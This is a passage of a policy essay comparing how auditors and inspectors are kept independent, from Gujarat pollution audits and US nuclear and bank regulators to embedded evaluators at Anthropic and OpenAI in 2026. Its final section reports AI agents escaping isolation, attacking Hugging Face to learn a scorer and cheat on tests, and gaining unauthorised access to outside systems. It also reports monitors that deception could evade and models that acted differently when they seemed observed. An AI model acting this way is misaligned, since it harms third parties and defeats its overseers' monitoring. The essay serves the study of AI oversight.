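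Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to punish the pollution reported, as Becker's deterrence condition predicts.

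### Why the parts cannot be separated

The trial tested random assignment, pooled fees, backchecks and accuracy pay as one package. There were too few plants to test each part on its own, so nobody can tell how much of the 80% came from changing who paid the auditors. Reported pollution jumped just as accuracy pay began, and only at the plants with assigned auditors, which hints that accuracy pay had an effect. But other things could have changed between the two years.

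Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part of the reform would be weak alone. An auditor who receives a higher flat fee but is never checked can still take a bribe. Backchecks help less if plants choose their auditors, because lenient auditors still win clients. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements.

The backchecks deterred cheating partly because each auditor filed so many readings. If each reading independently has a 20% chance of a backcheck, the probability that none of an auditor's n false readings is checked is 0.8ⁿ, which is 80% for one false reading and 11% for ten. An auditor who cheats routinely will almost certainly have some false readings checked, although the backcheck must also be clear enough to prove that they were false.

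### What Gujarat kept

The board's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but the scheme rested on a court order, and the court did not agree to the changes until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state, and plants have paid a fixed fee. As of 2019, however, the board had not introduced on-site backchecks. 3ie suggests that this may have been due to a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, and reports that officials still scrutinised the audit reports themselves. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the model and did not adopt it.

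Gujarat therefore kept the parts that stop a plant from choosing a lenient auditor and left out the part most likely to catch an auditor who takes a bribe. The trial's results do not show how well this reduced version works. India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Only six assessed how much air pollution the plant emitted, according to CAG's *Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat*. The audit reports were also not public, according to Water Today's *CAG dissatisfied with Gujarat pollution panel's functioning*, so residents and researchers could not check them.

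India adopted national rules for environmental auditors in August 2025. The rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require random assignment and bar auditors from having a financial interest in the plants they audit, but another clause allows auditors to take on work assigned by the company. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and do not require backchecks. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that they do not address the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid. The Gujarat experiment had a clear result and the regulator as a partner from the start, but it has only partly changed the practice it tested.

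### Corporate audit after Enron

Financial auditing in the United States had a similar problem but was reformed differently. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron. In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects samples of their work and can fine them. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt this.

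The PCAOB partly answers the question of who checks the auditors, but it is vulnerable because the SEC appoints its members and can remove them. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The final law omitted that provision, but in July the PCAOB's chair left at the request of the SEC's new chairman.

### What a second inspector could check in an AI company

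A backcheck works well for pollution because there is an agreed way to measure it. The legal limit for particles from a boiler was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and procedures. If an auditor's readings were consistently far lower than the college's, chance was unlikely to explain the difference.

No such procedure exists for the risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon or will escape its developer's control. Two honest teams can get different results because one prompts the model more skilfully or gives it better tools, or because the developer updated the model between the two tests. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 report by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, that models behaved differently depending on who seemed to be using them. The effects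 were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. An unannounced visit will usually catch a factory that cleans up before scheduled ones, but an unannounced test of a model may not help if the model can recognise the test.

Some parts of an AI audit could still be repeated. A second team could rerun an automated test on a saved copy of the model, search the logs for tests the company ran but did not report, or try to break a safeguard the company claims to have. It could also check who could copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Deciding whether the evidence justifies releasing the model takes judgment, and for that a second team could only review the same evidence independently. Backchecks would therefore be good at exposing invented or selectively reported results, but much worse at finding a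 danger that nobody had thought to test for.

### Proposals that leave the developer paying

The most detailed plan for auditing AI developers is *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026). They want outside auditors to use confidential information to verify companies' safety and security claims, and to examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Only the highest level meets the standard that no assurance should rest on a developer's word, and Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

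Their plan would make auditors disclose financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. It would also create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They say that payment arrangements which make auditors less dependent on their clients "should also be urgently explored". Gujarat has tried one such arrangement, though only together with backchecks and random assignment. Some of the plan's contributors work for organisations that already test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practical problems but may also gain from more demand for audits.

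Illinois has gone further than any other American state by making audits compulsory. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

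Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer can still reward leniency through its choice of whom to hire the following year, as Gujarat's plants did. In some ways Illinois has weaker safeguards than the system that failed in Gujarat. Its law requires auditors to be competent but does not require the state to certify them, and it does not limit how long an auditor may keep a client.

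The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, including whether it follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and state officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, far less than the $200 million gain in the earlier example of a skipped safety test.

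Politics helps explain the compromise. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, which disappeared during negotiations heavily influenced by industry. In Illinois, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5, lists Anthropic among those whose concerns led to amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of confidential information. A company the law will cover therefore helped shape the terms of its own audit, though this is ordinary lobbying and doesn't prove capture.

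| Question | Gujarat's old system | The Gujarat trial | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and can dismiss the watcher? | The plant | The researchers, by random draw. The plant could not dismiss the auditor | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool, with accuracy pay in the second year | The developer, but not according to the result |
| What can the watcher see without permission? | The plant, on dates arranged in advance | The same for auditors, but the colleges came unannounced | Whatever is reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
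| Who can start an inquiry? | The court order required yearly audits | The same, with random backchecks | The law requires yearly audits, and the public can report serious incidents |
| What must follow a finding? | The board could fine or close the plant but made little use of the reports | The same powers, which the board used mainly against the worst polluters | Publication with redactions, and possibly a penalty of up to $3 million |
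| Who checks the watcher? | The board, which could withdraw certification | The engineering colleges | The law names nobody |

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system instead. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competition between certifiers would reveal which approaches work. Losing the legal protection could also cost a company far more than an Illinois fine.

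The certifiers would compete for developers' business, as Gujarat's auditors competed for plants, and one way to compete is to demand less of the developers. Ball recognises the danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards. The Gujarat results suggest that government supervision will not be enough by itself, since the board there could already withdraw an auditor's certification. Assigning certifiers to developers at random would address the problem more directly, but it would also remove much of the competition that Ball values.

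### Five developers and four auditors

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. In a country with only five frontier developers and four organisations competent to audit them, a public body could still draw each developer's auditor at random, after excluding any with a recent financial tie. Each appointment should last more than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex fields such as financial audit, where learning a client's books takes a lot of work. The developer should not be able to end an appointment early, and the auditor should not be able to extend it by pleasing the developer.

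A levy on developers could fund the audits. An Illinois law already makes large developers pay a proportional share of the state's costs of administering it, and a legislature could extend such a levy to cover auditors' fees. The fees would have to be high enough to attract scarce specialists. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, and that access to documents is useless without access to people. Cheap audits would probably fail, as they did in Gujarat, because the auditors could not afford to do the work.

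Backchecks would need a different design, in which a second team rechecks part of every audit. If each of the year's five audits instead had a 20% chance of a complete recheck, about one year in three would pass with no recheck. If an audit contained 200 repeatable tests, the second team could choose 40 of them at random after the auditor had submitted its results. Developers would have to keep complete test logs and saved copies of their models so that the second team was testing the same thing. A government testing institute or a university group could do the rechecks, as long as it did not compete for the main audits.

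Auditors' pay should depend on accuracy only for results that another team can reproduce. If auditors lost money whenever their broader judgments differed from the second team's, they would have a reason to guess what that team would say. An auditor who noticed a danger that everyone else had missed might keep quiet about it.

Random assignment cannot solve the problems caused by having few auditors. A regulator with only four would hesitate to ban one even for very bad work, so it would need lesser penalties, such as fines or a smaller share of the audits. The auditors may also have trained together and share assumptions with the developers, in which case choosing among them at random does little to protect against cultural capture. Yearly audits also leave long gaps, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes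 its models. Regulators of nuclear plants and large banks have faced a similar problem, and some keep inspectors on site.

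## Resident inspectors in nuclear plants and examiners in banks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, and the agencies that supervise the largest American banks keep staff inside the firms year-round. A resident inspector learns what a normal day looks like, hears what employees worry about and is already there when something breaks. In the worst failures, the inspectors or their agency already had much of the evidence but misunderstood it or did too little about it. Cultural capture, in which inspectors come to share the firm's outlook, is the obvious danger, but it doesn't fully explain these failures.

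### Desks inside the firm

The NRC first tried resident inspectors at nuclear plants in 1974 and launched the programme fully in 1978, according to its *Resident Inspector Program*. Each plant has at least two resident inspectors, and in 2022 the NRC had about 150. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and take safety complaints from plant employees. Federal rules require plant owners to give the inspectors unfettered access. Inspectors usually live near the plant, but the NRC discourages them from socialising with plant employees and does not let them stay at one plant for more than seven years.

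Resident inspectors watch and report, while their superiors decide on any serious penalty. The NRC can suspend or revoke a plant's licence, but by 2004 it had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep. Plant owners and other licence holders pay fees that fund most of the agency's budget, about $546 million of $626 million in fiscal 2004. Unlike the factories in Gujarat, they can't hire a more lenient inspector.

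The largest banks have resident examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, and from the Federal Reserve, mainly its New York branch. In 2017 the OCC had 517 examiners on bank premises, about 65% of its large-bank force, and the New York Fed had roughly 200, according to National Mortgage News' *New OCC head scraps plan to move big-bank examiners off-site*. The examiners work in separate offices with direct access to the bank's information systems. Their findings are confidential, because news of a weakness could start a run on the bank. This precaution is sensible, but it means outsiders can rarely tell whether an examiner has been too lenient.

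### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 the operator of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of its reactor vessel. Boric acid, which plants dissolve in the cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of carbon steel. A stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding in the pressurised water, and it had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the corrosion had lasted at least four years, and estimated that the lid could have held for another 2 to 13 months. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the fullest account.

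There had been plenty of warnings. Unexplained leakage from the cooling system ran at about 0.06 gallons a minute until 1998, when it rose as high as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty valve. After the owner, FirstEnergy, repaired the valve, leakage settled at between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, still well above the earlier rate. The NRC did not pursue it because the limit was 1 gallon a minute. Workers had seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the reactor building, but between late 1998 and May 2001 they cleaned boric acid off them 28 times. Acid and rust also kept clogging the filters on the radiation monitors.

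A FirstEnergy official later reported having shown one of the two resident inspectors photographs in 2000 of rust-coloured acid on the lid itself. The inspector did not remember them, but told GAO that he would not have thought them significant and would have assumed that the company would clean the lid before restarting. The other inspector would also have left the cleaning to the company. FirstEnergy had not cleaned the lid, although its records indicated that it had.

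The NRC knew more than the people it had posted at the plant. It had understood for about three decades that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and had written to plant owners about it in 1988, but the regional inspector who oversaw the work on the lid in 2000 did not know about those letters. In *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, the agency's inspector general, Bell (2004), noted that the resident inspector had reported the plant's condition to a regional manager, but that other managers who should have evaluated it were never told. The NRC also inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer.

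The second failure came after the NRC had begun to worry. In spring 2001 a plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the same kind of tubes. The NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its plant shut down to refuel at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close FirstEnergy's plant, then settled for a shutdown on 16 February.

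The inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the owner, and that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would shut a plant. The commission's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected both findings on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*. He replied that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that there was no significant safety concern, that the cracks turned out to be about as bad as the staff had predicted, and that nobody had known about the corrosion. He conceded only that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the precautions FirstEnergy was offering.

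An accurate prediction about the cracks was a weak reason to postpone the inspection, because regulators order inspections partly to find problems nobody suspects. Meserve was right, though, that it is unfair to judge a decision about cracks by a hole that nobody had suspected. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and even the underestimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepted. The NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut a plant, and it did not explain its decision in writing for more than a year. GAO therefore could not judge whether the decision was reasonable, which makes the inspector general's claim about motive hard to prove or disprove.

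One rule did automatically require an owner to shut down a reactor within 36 hours of finding a leak in its pressure boundary, which includes the vessel and its lid. Meserve acknowledged that the staff could not use this rule to close Davis-Besse without an established leak. Establishing one required the inspection that FirstEnergy wanted to postpone. A rule like this gives an owner a reason not to look for leaks, so it needs a second rule that treats an owner who fails to inspect by a fixed date as if they had found one.

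The NRC objected that GAO had overlooked how heavily the agency must rely on plant owners for complete and accurate information. Any regulator with two inspectors and thousands of company reports a year at each plant has to rely on the company in this way. Even an inspector on site can therefore end up accepting the company's account without verifying it.

### Bank examiners who saw the problem

After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the New York Fed, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim could question anyone, as long as his report stayed secret. His 2009 report described examiners who were afraid to contradict their bosses, managers who watered down findings to reach a consensus, and too much deference to the banks. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the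 capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the quotation, and he refused. Beim told ProPublica that staff had noticed the risks building up before the crisis and given long presentations about them, but no meeting had ended with a decision to act. The report became public only because an official inquiry into the crisis released it in 2011.

Beim had recommended hiring outspoken experts. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with 13 years' experience in bank compliance, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and worked inside Goldman Sachs until the Fed fired her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made the recordings public in 2014.

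Some of the recordings concern a deal in which the Spanish bank Santander paid Goldman about $40 million to hold shares for a few years, which made Santander's finances look stronger. The senior Fed official at Goldman, Michael Silva, called the deal "legal but shady". Segarra had found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get the Fed's non-objection first. When a Goldman executive said the clause was only for the firm's own benefit, the examiners moved on. Afterwards one of them worried that pressing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals.

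Segarra was dismissed after a separate dispute over whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She had compared its documents with the detailed policies of Morgan Stanley and Barclays and concluded that it did not. Silva pointed to Goldman's published code of conduct, which covered employees' personal conflicts but not those arising from the firm's deals. A committee of officials from across the Federal Reserve sided with Silva. Segarra never appeared before the committee, and the New York Fed would not say whether the committee had seen her evidence, according to Truthout's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra’s Finding on Goldman*, a reprint of ProPublica's follow-up.

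The New York Fed says it fired Segarra for poor performance. Some colleagues found her abrasive, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on the merits, so the reason remains in dispute. The recordings are better evidence of how examiners talked about a bank when they thought the conversation was private than of why she was fired. A later study by the Federal Reserve's own inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2017) offers an explanation that doesn't assume corruption. The possible repercussions for an employee who speaks up are certain and immediate, while any gain to the organisation is uncertain.

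The San Francisco Fed supervised Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve Board (2023) found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had done too little about those they identified. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, three times the average for its peers (regreport.info, *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). Examiners had found weaknesses in its business model several times but did not lower its overall rating until August 2022, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

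Michael Barr, the Fed official who led the review, partly blamed an earlier policy shift that lowered supervisory standards. He took office in July 2022, so he was to some extent judging his predecessors. If he was right, the examiners' reluctance came partly from their own leadership, and rules about socialising with bankers would not have cured it. Follow-up is still slow. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve OIG reported that most of the findings it reviewed at large banks stayed open for several months after the banks submitted evidence of a fix. Long lists of open findings make it harder to tell which ones are urgent.

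### What happens when two regulators rate the same bank

We can't learn how lenient supervisors usually are from cases chosen because they went wrong. The best measurement comes from *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by the economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi. They studied state-chartered banks, which a state regulator and a federal one take turns examining every 12 or 18 months. Both rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. The law fixes whose turn it is, so a bank cannot wait for the more lenient examiner. The economists compared the two regulators' ratings of the same bank, so the results do not depend on whether some states have weaker banks.

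According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and the states partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse assets and lower profits under federal supervisors, and held more capital for their size. The main sample covered banks with assets below $10 billion and ratings of 3 or better from 1996 to 2010.

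Agarwal and colleagues found that leniency by state regulators was associated with more bank failures and lower repayment of government aid, which suggests that the federal examiners' tougher ratings were often more accurate. The banks were mostly small and had visiting examiners, so the study measures how a regulator's incentives affect its judgment but does not test the effect of stationing examiners inside a firm.

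The gap arose because state regulators gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient to win jobs at banks, though in a 2012 draft Agarwal and colleagues had thought that capture by industry might explain some of the differences between states. A state official who goes easy on a bank because the town needs its loans does not fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, since the industry need not have done anything to influence the official, but depositors still bear the risk. A government that hopes its country's AI companies will bring growth could be lenient for the same reason.

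Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied job moves directly in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), using the published CVs of banking regulators. They found that moves in both directions between regulators and banks increased when enforcement was intense. If examiners were trading leniency for jobs, more of them should have left for banks when enforcement was weak. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi thought a "schooling" explanation fitted better, in which banks pay for people who understand demanding rules, so strictness can help an examiner's career.

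Averages like these do not rule out individual abuses. In 2014 news broke that a New York Fed examiner who had moved to Goldman had received confidential information from a former colleague. The schooling explanation is also compatible with cultural capture, since an examiner can enforce the rules strictly and still share the industry's view of which risks matter. Dudley had spent 21 years at Goldman before he joined the Fed.

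In *The Benefits of Capture* (2012), the law professor Dorit Reiss argues that closeness also has benefits, because firms tell friendly regulators things they don't tell hostile ones. She argues that whether a close relationship serves the public has to be studied case by case. But in one of her own examples, an FAA inspector apparently warned of cracks in Southwest Airlines' aircraft as early as 2003, and nothing happened because a more senior inspector was close to the airline's management. Agency staff also told Southwest when inspections were coming.

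### The six questions

| Question | Resident nuclear inspectors | Examiners in the largest banks |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and can dismiss the watcher? | The NRC, whose commissioners the president nominates and the Senate confirms. President Trump dismissed one of them in 2025 | The OCC or the Fed. The New York Fed's board chooses its president, subject to approval in Washington |
| Who pays? | Mostly licence holders, through compulsory fees | Charges on banks fund the OCC. The Fed pays from its own income |
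| What can the watcher see without permission? | Almost everything on site, though nobody has time to look at it all | The bank's information systems and its managers |
| Who can start an inquiry? | The inspectors and their agency. Plant employees can bring them complaints | The examiners, within limits their superiors set |
| What must follow a finding? | Shutdown for a proven leak in the pressure boundary. Otherwise the agency has wide discretion | Usually a demand that the bank fix the problem, which may stay open for a long time |
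| Who checks the watcher? | The NRC's inspector general, GAO and Congress | Inspectors general and Congress. State banks also have a second regulator |

Resident inspectors and bank examiners have far better access than Boeing's representatives or Gujarat's auditors, and they depend far less on the firm for their jobs. Their weak point is the response required after they find a problem.

### Rotation, pairs and a view from outside

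Rotation is the usual protection against inspectors growing too close to a firm. According to the NRC (1997), its old five-year limit appeared to have kept inspectors objective, but it was also losing experience, so it planned to try seven years. The New York Fed moves its examiners every three to five years. But if Beim's supervisor was right that capture sets in within three weeks, rotating them every few years is much too late. Each replacement also joins the same office and reports to the same bosses.

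The loss of knowledge when inspectors rotate can be serious. In 2002 the median senior resident inspector had spent about three years at their current plant, while the reactor lid at Davis-Besse had been corroding for at least four. An inspector who arrived there in 2000 would have found leakage of around 0.2 gallons a minute and could easily have assumed it was normal. Overlapping postings and long-run charts of each plant's readings would help, and neither costs much.

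Having two inspectors protects against one who is lazy or corrupt, but at Davis-Besse both had the same gap in their training, and both would have trusted the company to clean the lid. A second inspector with different expertise, or from a different agency, is more likely to notice something new. The alternating bank examinations use this principle, and they also let outsiders measure how the two regulators differ. But a bank may get contradictory signals if one regulator relaxes what the other has just tightened.

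In 2013 a team of current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada, Singapore and the International Monetary Fund advised the OCC to move most of its resident examiners into shared government offices. The OCC (2014) agreed to station fewer people in banks, rotate them every five years, and expand its group of specialists who compare banks, from 21 people to 100. But the number of examiners on site rose from 430 in 2015 to 517 in 2017. That year the agency's new head, the former banker Joseph Otting, cancelled the move. The OCC cited Manhattan rents and the time examiners would lose travelling. As a result, nobody learned whether examiners in their own offices would have been tougher, or how much information they would have missed.

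Comparing firms mainly helps with problems that inspectors fail to recognise. A specialist who had followed boric acid at other plants would have been much more likely to understand the photographs from Davis-Besse. Comparison helps less when an agency understands a problem but lets it continue. The Fed tried to deal with that by moving important decisions from individual branches to system-wide committees, which Dudley told the Senate would promote objectivity. A distant committee is harder for one bank to influence, but such a committee also overruled Segarra without hearing from her.

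Inspectors who disagree with their superiors should be able to present their evidence to the deciding body in their own words. Each finding should also have a deadline for fixing the problem. If the deadline is missed, a penalty or lower rating should follow unless a named official gives written reasons for waiting. Under this rule, someone would have had to justify any delay in acting on each of Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open warnings. Examiners might record fewer problems to avoid setting deadlines, so a second team would have to check a sample of what they left out.

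At a frontier developer, recognising a warning would be the harder problem. The NRC had known about boric acid for thirty years, but nobody has comparable experience of what a dangerous model looks like early on. Resident inspectors would need time with engineers, a record of how each model behaved before its latest change, and colleagues at other developers to compare notes with. They would also need a legal right to be there, which the outside evaluators who have begun working inside AI companies lack.

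## Independent evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested frontier models over the internet, shortly before release. They could see how a model answered but not how the developer used it internally. Inside the company, a model might write code, run experiments and help train its successor, with fewer restrictions than the public version. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company, with much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two, at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies took part voluntarily.

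### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Agents are models that carry out tasks on their own, such as changing software, and the monitoring system searches records of their work for signs of harmful behaviour.

The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses. The monitoring missed some of the agents' activity altogether, and the monitors were unreliable against deliberate deception. METR judged one flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it. Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours of hearing about it.

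The quick repair is encouraging, but fixing a bug presumably demanded little of Anthropic. The pilot did not show how the company would respond to a finding that required it to delay a model. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report describes no formal procedure for cases where Anthropic refuses to act. The report also does not mention any check of whether staff reviewed the monitors' warnings in time to prevent harm.

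### Six days at OpenAI

The second assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test used tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

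OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic, but the monitoring did not cover the tests in which the attack began. An outsider who knew only the percentage would have had no reason to ask about those tests. Anthropic later disclosed three cases in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI.

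OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate. Three investigators planned two days on site but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their terms and limitations along with their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Most concerned what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence. It also excluded similar behaviour during training since May, and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure,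 which continued after 13 July.

OpenAI's reason for the end date was that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, which the investigators' evidence supported. But the restrictions left OpenAI to give the public its own account of the company's conduct, while the independent investigators covered what the agents had done. OpenAI did hire the security firm CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate key findings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company's 37-page report and the investigators' 91-page analysis came out on the same day. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand.

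The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, 1.2 million entries from the board where agents left messages, and time with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request data and rely on what the company sent.

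Until the third visit, the evaluators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They then received a larger set, which led them to revise their report substantially. For example, they learned that a term they had taken for the phase of a project was an agent's name. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have known much less and got some of it wrong.

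The investigators tested whether the larger set was complete by taking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. The test resembles the backchecks in Gujarat, except that OpenAI had supplied both sets of records.

The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Investigators who need a developer's model to read the evidence still depend on that developer, even if their contract guarantees independence.

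METR found that many of the test's tasks were accidentally impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas earlier reports had said they wanted to steal the answers. Hiding the answers better to prevent a recurrence would therefore not remove the agents' main reason for attacking.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators said that, apart from redactions they had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their findings, but disclosed in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. The disclosure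 is to METR's credit, but it is also direct evidence that depending on invitations, which bank examiners do not need, affects what evaluators write.

### The September promises and what followed

Developers have some reasons of their own to admit evaluators. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". An evaluator who found the weakness behind such an incident early could save a company from both.

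In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and committed his company to hosting outside evaluators permanently (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). They would have desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic could redact information that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to third parties or a security risk, but it could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable.

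OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support for the idea.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic was also working with the evaluator SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of models from Anthropic's rival.

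OpenAI moved more cautiously. In September it published principles for outside assessors, which include time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). On 16 November it announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

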